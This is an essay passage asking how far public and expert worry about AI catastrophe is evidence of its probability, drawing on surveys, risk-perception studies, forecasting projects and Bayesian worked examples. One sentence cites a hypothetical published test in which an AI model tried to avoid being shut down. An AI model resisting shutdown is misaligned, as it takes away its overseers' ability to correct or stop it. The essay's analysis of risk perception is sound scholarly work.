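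Everyday worry about AI has grown since 2023. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Elsey and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and estimated that 44 per cent worried at least a fair amount, up from 28 per cent in April 2023. There is about a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person from 2025 would be more worried than one from 2023, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Almost all of the increase came before autumn 2024.

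In 2025, people who worried more about AI also tended to agree more strongly with the statement that it poses severe dangers. But those who agreed with that statement also tended to agree with statements about biased algorithms and privacy. Elsey and Moss think the answers reflect a general tendency to be concerned about AI. If so, worry would be a poor guide to the particular harm a person expects.

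*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent. That figure doesn't show how worried the researchers were.

### Present harms and extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Each participant read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none.

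Participants then rated capability (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), likelihood (how likely each outcome was within the next ten years), and impact (how significant the outcome would be if it happened). In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, present harms scored clearly higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact.

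Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people see AI as more capable of causing it. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. They found no consistent sign that the same headlines made people take present harms less seriously.

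In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes, but none of the three ratings in the article measured worry. Participants thought present harms were more likely, and the researchers described this as greater concern.

The experiments therefore can't show that people worry more about present harms because those harms are more concrete. People's judgments of how likely each harm is are enough to explain the result. AI systems already produce biased decisions and false information, so someone who thinks carefully about the evidence should rate those harms as more likely within ten years than extinction. Concreteness could still contribute by making present harms easier to recall and therefore seem more likely, as the availability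 heuristic predicts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how much people worry about a present harm and about extinction when they consider the two equally likely.

The impact ratings are harder to explain by likelihood. If the ratings are taken literally, participants considered the end of humanity about as significant as biased algorithms or lost jobs. They may have given high scores to anything serious, which would leave little room at the top of the scale for extinction. Or they may have failed to respond to how much larger the harm would be, as people did in the studies of fear and the number of deaths. The ratings alone do not favour either explanation.

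*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test that seems more favourable to concreteness, in which 1,063 people responded to different messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and to the lack of personal connection in stories about extinction. But the messages also differed in how likely and how near the harm was, and willingness to act is not the same as worry.

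The reasons people give suggest that they are calm at least partly because of what they believe. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the June survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities later asked people who disagreed why they did. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these people thought other threats were closer. Another 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. These are reasons for disagreeing with a policy statement, and people may not know what causes their feelings. Still, many of the reasons concern how likely the danger is or how soon it might come, and few people said they could not imagine it.

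### Dread and the unknown

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues applied the psychometric paradigm to generative AI. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate how risky seven digital hazards were. The participants then rated each hazard on five qualities related to dread, including lack of control and fatal consequences, and on four related to the unknown factor. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

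| Hazard | Risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the most unfamiliar of the seven hazards, but participants rated only browsing the internet as less risky. Carbone and colleagues place AI in the high-dread part of their map, although its dread score ranked in the middle of the seven and was only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Individual participants who found AI more unfamiliar did not tend to rate it as riskier. Their ratings of its risk had a correlation of −0.05 with the unknown factor, compared with 0.47 with dread. These figures give little support to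 Carbone and colleagues' suggestion that unfamiliarity with new technology shapes public concern.

Dread accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in how risky people thought AI was, based on the correlation between the two. That is close to Sjöberg's estimates for other hazards. The direction of causation is uncertain, since people may have rated AI higher on dread because they already considered it dangerous.

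The study has little bearing on worry about extinction. Participants rated generative AI in a list of online threats, after reading a definition of it as software that produces text, images or video, with ChatGPT as one of the examples. Like those for the AI entry in the Basel Risk Norms, the ratings are of a technology rather than a catastrophe. A chatbot and an AI system that escapes human control could be far apart on the map.

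### Why women rate AI as riskier

Surveys often find that women are warier of AI than men. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues investigated why in *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), using a November 2023 survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. NDTV reports that participants rated from one to ten whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, and that women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5.5, so both groups leaned slightly towards seeing more benefit than risk.

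*Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two main reasons for the gap. One is that women are more averse to risk in general. The researchers measured this by asking people to choose between a sure $1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of $2,000. The two options have the same expected value, so a preference for the sure sum reflects a dislike of uncertainty rather than a belief about the odds. The other is that women are more exposed to economic harm from AI, as estimated from their education and occupation. If that is right, some of the gap reflects a real difference in danger.

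The study also included an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the stated probability that this would be good for its workforce overall. As the probability fell, women's support for the plan fell more sharply than men's. Northeastern University (2026) reports that women were more sceptical than men only when the economic outcome was uncertain.

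Since men and women read the same probabilities, the gap in support need not come from different beliefs about how likely AI is to help. A person who calls AI "risky" may be expressing a dislike of gambling with other people's jobs. Women were more wary, but they also responded to the probability more than men did, which suggests that they weren't ignoring the odds. The experiment measured support for a company's decision rather than worry, and the harm was economic, so fear of a catastrophe may respond to probability differently.

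The gap between men and women also depends on the kind of harm. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports that women scored higher than men on fear that machines will revolt (3.10 against 2.95), while men scored higher on anxiety about losing their jobs to AI (2.95 against 2.83). Both differences are very small compared with the variation within each sex. People can also be more wary of AI without being more likely to believe in the capabilities that extinction scenarios usually involve. In the April 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss, women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI research but less likely to think that AI would become more intelligent than people.

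### Vividness and control

No published experiment seems to have varied how vividly an AI disaster was described, or how controllable AI seemed, and then measured worry and judged probability separately. The claim that worry about an AI catastrophe depends on mental images and lack of control is therefore an extrapolation from findings about other hazards.

An unplanned comparison of two polls suggests that the way AI is described affects how much harm people expect from it. In January 2023, pollsters at Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and found that 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss described AI differently and found that 48 per cent did. They suggest that Monmouth's wording may have made people imagine a hostile machine. However, they also offered more answer options, and the samples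 differed, so the wording may explain only part of the gap. Both polls measured expected harm rather than worry.

The Zurich headlines do not isolate the effect of vividness, because readers of a headline about extinction also learn that somebody considers the danger real. Human-like descriptions of AI might make its dangers easier to picture, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on such descriptions, concludes that their specific effect still needs testing.

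A further difficulty is that control means something different in the case of AI. When psychologists ask whether a driver feels in control, they are asking whether one person can avoid a crash. The usual fear about AI is that nobody will be able to control it, and that this would cause a catastrophe. In the Rethink Priorities study of people who disagreed with the extinction statement, 9 per cent treated control as a reason to think a catastrophe unlikely, saying that AI would remain under human control and so would not be a threat.

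An experiment that made AI seem less controllable would probably change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe as well as their feelings, and both changes could be reasonable. To find out whether lack of control affects worry independently of probability, researchers could tell every participant the same probability of catastrophe, vary only whether people could intervene once it began, and check afterwards what probability each participant believed.

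## What worry about AI says about the probability of catastrophe

Suppose a software engineer says she lies awake worrying that AI will wipe out humanity. A listener who concludes that an AI catastrophe is probable has inferred from her worry that she has a high credence in a catastrophe, and from her credence that the available evidence supports a high probability. As with the woman below the dam, either inference can fail without the other. For example, if the engineer estimates the probability from how anxious she feels, the listener can reliably infer her credence from her worry, but that credence is poor evidence of the actual danger.

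Inferring people's credence from their worry, and then what the evidence supports from their credence, gives weaker evidence than either inference alone. Suppose 60 per cent of people would have a high credence if the evidence supported a high risk, and 20 per cent would if it did not. Suppose also that 60 per cent of people with a high credence are very worried, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, a link about as strong as the one between worry and perceived risk in health research. Then 52 per cent of people would be very worried if the evidence supported a high risk (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and 44 per cent would be if it did not (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). The separate inferences have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1.5, but together they have a ratio of about 1.2.

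This calculation assumes that the danger affects people's worry only through their beliefs. If people also respond emotionally to signs of danger that their beliefs don't reflect, worry could be better evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Why ideal worry would not be enough

Even perfectly rational worry would not reveal a probability. Suppose a person's worry always followed the rule

worry = probability × severity

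where severity is how bad the outcome would be in that person's eyes. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and a severity of 1 has a worry of 0.1. Someone who gives it a 0.1 per cent chance but feels it would be 100 times worse also has a worry of 0.1. The two are equally worried, although their credences differ by a factor of 100.

People could easily differ this much about how bad human extinction would be. One person may count only the eight billion people alive today, while another also counts everyone who would otherwise have been born. When Schubert and colleagues asked people to consider the long-term future, more of them saw extinction as uniquely bad. An ideal worrier who changed her mind like this would worry more about AI without learning anything about how likely a catastrophe is.

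Some people worry about an AI catastrophe even though they think it very improbable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a group of sceptics whose median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1 per cent. Many of them still considered their own forecasts worryingly high. Someone who knew only that they were worried might have assumed that they thought a catastrophe much more likely.

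General worry about AI is even harder to interpret, because it combines worries about several harms. Under the same rule, a 50 per cent chance of losing a job, with a severity of 1, adds as much worry as a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction, with a severity of 1,000. The surveys suggest that most everyday worry about AI is not about extinction.

Severity can cancel out when we compare two of the same person's worries. If an ideal worrier thinks extinction would be equally bad whatever caused it, and worries twice as much about AI as about engineered viruses, she must think AI is twice as likely to cause it. But this gives only the ratio between her credences, which could be 20 and 10 per cent or 0.2 and 0.1 per cent.

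### A calculation from the shock experiment

Real worry responds to probability much less than ideal worry would. Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Sunstein reports that as the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the median payment rose from $7 to $10 to avoid the shock and from $1 to $18 to avoid losing $20.

Suppose a researcher privately tells a volunteer one of the two probabilities, and an observer sees only how much the volunteer offers to pay. The observer treats the payment as a stand-in for worry and tries to work out which probability the volunteer heard. To do so, he needs to know how much people's offers vary. Assume that the logarithms of the payments follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of people offer between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. If the volunteer offers exactly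 the higher median, the likelihood ratio for 99 per cent over 1 per cent is

likelihood ratio = exp(d² / 2), where d = ln(higher median / lower median)

If the volunteer offers the lower median, the ratio is 1 divided by this figure. The table shows the results for an observer who starts out 10 per cent confident that the volunteer heard "99 per cent".

| | Shock | Loss of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.36 | 2.89 |
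| Likelihood ratio for an offer at the higher median | 1.07 | 65 |
| Observer's credence after that offer | 11% | 88% |
| Observer's credence after an offer at the lower median | 9.4% | 0.2% |

The observer can be nearly certain of the answer after seeing an offer to avoid losing money, but learns little from an offer to avoid the shock. Even an offer of $100 to avoid the shock, ten times the higher median, has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4, which would raise the observer's credence from 10 to 21 per cent.

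The model is only an illustration, and its standard deviation is an assumption, though the contrast does not depend on the exact value. If it were 2, the ratios would be about 1.02 for the shock and 2.8 for the money. The medians also deserve some caution, because payments do not directly measure feelings and the related experiment on kisses failed to replicate.

The most important difference from AI is that the researchers told participants the probabilities. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, so people have to form their own estimates. The calculation therefore helps, at most, with inferring a person's credence from their worry. Even an observer who identified the volunteer's number with certainty would still not know whether the volunteer's belief was right.

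The hypotheses are also unusually far apart. People who disagree about AI may have credences of 1 and 20 per cent, and a feeling that barely differs between 1 and 99 per cent is unlikely to differ more between 1 and 20.

### Worry in a crowd

Weak evidence from many people can add up to strong evidence. If 100 people independently hear the same probability, and the geometric mean of their offers to avoid the shock is $10, the likelihood ratio is 1.066 to the hundredth power, or about 580. An observer who was 10 per cent sure that they heard "99 per cent" should now be more than 98 per cent sure. This is a good reason to pay more attention to a worried public than to one worried person.

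The argument depends on people's errors being independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for the case in which every pair of sources is equally correlated:

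n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here *J* is the number of people, ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors, and *n* is the number of independent people who would give equally good evidence. In the shock example, a person's error is the difference, on the logarithmic scale, between their offer and the typical offer for the probability they heard. The table applies the formula to the same 100 people.

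| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent people | Likelihood ratio | Observer's credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 580 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 24 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.13 | 11% |

As the crowd grows, *n*, the equivalent number of independent people, approaches 1 divided by ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a whole country provides no more information than two independent people. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low".

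Experts' judgments often correlate strongly. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. These correlations are probably higher than the correlations between the experts' errors, because good forecasters also agree when they are right. But experts share sources of error, since they tend to have similar training and work from the same data.

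Members of the public also share sources of information about AI, including news stories, films and prominent critics. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) analysed how to combine opinions that depend on each other for this reason. For example, if two people have each read ten articles, and eight of them are the same, they have read 12 different articles between them, not 20.

News coverage can also make many people more worried at once, even without giving them good reason to be. Sunstein describes an experiment by Kip Viscusi in which people heard conflicting accounts of a risk from government and industry. They gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever side it came from. Sunstein also cites studies in which people became more concerned after discussing a very unlikely danger, even though most of what they heard was reassuring. A month of articles about whether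 AI will kill everyone could therefore raise worry across a country even if most concluded that it will not.

An observer would also need to know how much a crowd would worry at each probability. In the shock example, he knows the typical offers are $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and a mistake about them would affect how he interprets every person in the crowd. A group that averages $10 may have heard "99 per cent", or it may have heard "1 per cent" and be a little more anxious than most groups. A larger sample would not distinguish the two.

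A public event at Harvard shows how one influence can move many people's estimates in the same direction. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk there and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare 89 audience members' estimates, before and after, of how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them, and the average rose from about 51 to 57 per cent. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This group also became more confident in its answers.

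For the overall change, Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favoring the hypothesis that people were more likely to raise their estimates than lower them over the hypothesis that both were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the event changed people's minds, but it is not a likelihood ratio for the danger of AI. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. If the arguments were good, the 29 people may have been right to raise their estimates. But they had all just heard the same arguments, so treating their new estimates as separate evidence would count one event 29 times.

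A person whose errors differ from everyone else's is therefore especially valuable. Broomell and Budescu describe Robin Hogarth's result that adding an expert who agrees less with the group can help more than adding the most accurate one. Similarly, if a hundred worried people have all read the same articles, another worried person who has read them adds almost no evidence. Someone who became worried through unrelated work before reading any of those articles adds more.

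### From belief to the evidence

A project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 suggests that even someone who knew exactly what well-informed people believe, feelings aside, could still be far from knowing what the evidence supports. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

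Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated on calls and online, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

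The final medians differ by a factor of about 170. If the evidence supports a single probability, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 13 or more. Intelligent people can therefore study the same arguments for weeks and still hold credences very far from what the evidence supports. The gap does not show how much experts usually differ, because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement.

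Part of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median probability for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years was 40 per cent, and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Someone who says that AI will probably end badly may therefore mean within a few decades or within a few centuries.

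Another possibility is that the evidence does not support any single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die that has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six, and the player doesn't know enough to be more precise. CSET recommends mathematical methods that represent this kind of ignorance explicitly instead of reducing it to one number.

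Worry cannot represent a range of probabilities. A moderately worried person may be confident that the risk is moderate, or may have no idea whether it is tiny or enormous. If the evidence supports only a range, two people can have quite different credences without either being mistaken.

### When an observer knows the reasons

An expert's worry is less useful as evidence to an observer who can examine the expert's reasons. Suppose half of unsound dams have a certain kind of crack, compared with 5 per cent of sound ones. An engineer who finds the crack becomes worried 80 per cent of the time. If there is no crack, she becomes worried 10 per cent of the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with the dam.

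A neighbour who knows only that she is worried can use her worry as evidence. She would be worried about 45 per cent of unsound dams and 13.5 per cent of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. If his credence that the dam was unsound started at 1 per cent, it should now be about 3 per cent.

If he sees the crack himself, he has better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and should go from 1 to about 9 per cent. Her worry then adds nothing, because engineers who find such a crack are equally likely to worry whether the dam is sound or not. Statisticians say that the crack *screens off* the worry. If *H* is the hypothesis that the dam is unsound, *E* is the crack and *W* is the engineer's worry, then

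P(H | E, W) = P(H | E)

If the neighbour counted both, he would be counting the same evidence twice and would arrive at about 25 per cent.

Suppose a researcher is worried about AI because a model tried to avoid being shut down in a published test. Someone who has read the report and can judge how much the test proves should base their estimate of the probability of catastrophe on the test, and should not raise it again because the researcher is worried.

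Screening off is complete only if the observer knows all the expert's reasons and can assess them as well as she can, which is seldom true in practice. An experienced researcher is more likely to know about contrary evidence and to notice a weak step in an argument. This is a reason to give her judgment some weight even after hearing her case. But the observer can learn her judgment more directly by asking for her credence than by observing her worry.

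### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

An expert may also know something she cannot explain. Suppose that engineers who find the crack worry about 80 per cent of unsound dams but only 40 per cent of sound ones, because they respond to details they could not list. Her worry then has a likelihood ratio of 2 even after the neighbour has seen the crack, so his credence should rise from 9 to about 17 per cent. If he dismissed her worry because she could give no further reason for it, he would be ignoring evidence.

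Similarly, an AI engineer who has watched hundreds of models in training may feel uneasy about one of them before she can explain why. Because its participants' views converged so little, the Forecasting Research Institute asks more generally how far their beliefs came from explicit arguments, from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews", or from influences unrelated to evidence.

However, the lack of agreement is not good evidence that worried people have hidden knowledge. If the concerned participants knew something they could not express, the sceptics may have too, and their judgments were the opposite. The groups could also describe some of the differences between their worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals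 did after humans arrived. An observer can assess both reasons without relying on anyone's feelings.

Worry more plausibly reflects knowledge that people can't put into words when they have had feedback on the subject. Engineers have had feedback about faults in models, but nobody has had any about extinction. Researchers could test whether engineers' unease is informative by asking them to rate it before a model is safety-tested and to write down every reason for it they can think of. If the ratings predicted which models had serious faults better than the written reasons did, observers should take the unease into account. It would still be evidence only about faults in particular models, and observers would need other evidence to judge how likely such faults are to cause a catastrophe.

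### When feelings lag behind beliefs

A person's feelings can also fail to reflect what they already know. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for years, writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that he found the argument for taking the risk seriously convincing long before he felt afraid. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured burnt cities, but when he thought about AI he could picture only "nano-bots", and not very well. He writes that many colleagues were in the same position and that "their head was convinced, but not their gut".

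At first, Carlsmith took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He later gave it less weight, partly because he kept feeling surprised by things he had expected. For example, he had believed that language models would improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. He compares this with how people react to a terminal diagnosis. They always knew they would die, and their earlier calm was not evidence against it.

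Carlsmith uses probability theory to show why a person should not wait for such reactions. A rational person's credence today equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each one. Suppose her credence is *c*, and there is a probability *q* that it will later be *x* times as high. That possibility contributes *q* × *x* × *c* to the average, and since the average is *c*, *q* cannot be more than 1/*x*. Someone with a credence of 1 per cent in an AI catastrophe should therefore think she has at most a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching 2 per cent, and at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 10 per cent. If she fully expects to be much more convinced once she sees a more capable system, her present credence is too low.

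A person can still reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, gives the example of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign further down the river will say so. She should expect to pass that point without seeing a sign, and her credence that she will die will then rise to 10 per cent. A jump to 50 per cent would need some other explanation.

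Carlsmith applied this reasoning to his own estimate. In 2021 he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. These figures imply a risk of about 8 per cent if such systems exist. He realised that he expected to be "very scared" when he faced such systems, more scared than an 8 per cent risk seemed to justify. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

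The problem of severity applies to this part of the argument. An 8 per cent chance that everyone will die is already a good reason to be very scared, so expecting to be scared does not show that 8 per cent is too low. One of Carlsmith's own comparisons supports this point. He writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but a soldier at the front knows what a casualty means. The soldier's experience is a good guide to how bad a death is, but the journalist's figures are a better guide to how many there will be. Carlsmith may have had other good reasons to raise his estimate, but fear of a future machine only weakly supports a higher probability.

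Carlsmith recognises that feelings can also be too strong. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate in advance. Whether to trust a future feeling depends on whether it will come from new information or from a known bias, which Carlsmith calls "a judgment call". He generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen what happened. He also thinks gut feelings can still be an important signal, and warns readers to be wary of anyone who tells them to ignore their gut.

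People may have practical reasons not to let their feelings match their beliefs. Carlsmith doubts that making a catastrophe more vivid is always productive. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to his essay, describes the personal costs, and some benefits, of coming to feel what its writer already believed about death and AI. A researcher who stays calm so that she can sleep and work may give catastrophe the same probability as a colleague who can do neither.

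### Explaining worry does not refute it

Worry about AI that comes entirely from a film has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a listener's credence. Suppose he put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent, raised it to 12 after hearing how worried the software engineer was, and then learned that a film was the only cause. He should go back to 10 per cent but no lower, because the film would have frightened her whether or not AI was dangerous.

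There is a partial exception when many capable people have looked hard for good reasons to expect a catastrophe and found only bad ones. Their failure is some evidence that good reasons do not exist. But an observer has to examine the reasons to learn this, because he can find out that dread or vivid images make people worry without finding out what other grounds they have.

The same doubts apply to a lack of worry. People may be calm because they have judged the risk to be small, because they cannot picture it, because they have never lived through anything like it, or because they have given up hope. In the shock model, an offer at the lower median reduces the observer's credence only from 10 to 9.4 per cent. If the offers of 100 people whose errors are correlated at 0.5 average the lower median, the credence falls to about 9 per cent.

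Sunstein also suggests that people sometimes treat a risk as zero to avoid the anxiety of living with it. He quotes the sociologist Kai Erikson, who studied survivors of the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in West Virginia, which followed the collapse of a coal-waste dam. Erikson wrote that people stay sane partly by agreeing to "share an illusion that they are safe". Survivors of a disaster can lose that illusion and come to overestimate the danger, so neither their fear nor their neighbours' calm is a reliable measure of it.

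A superforecaster who remains calm after 80 hours of study is in a better position to judge the risk than someone who has never considered it. But she can state her forecast and reasons, and an observer who knows both will learn little more from her calm.
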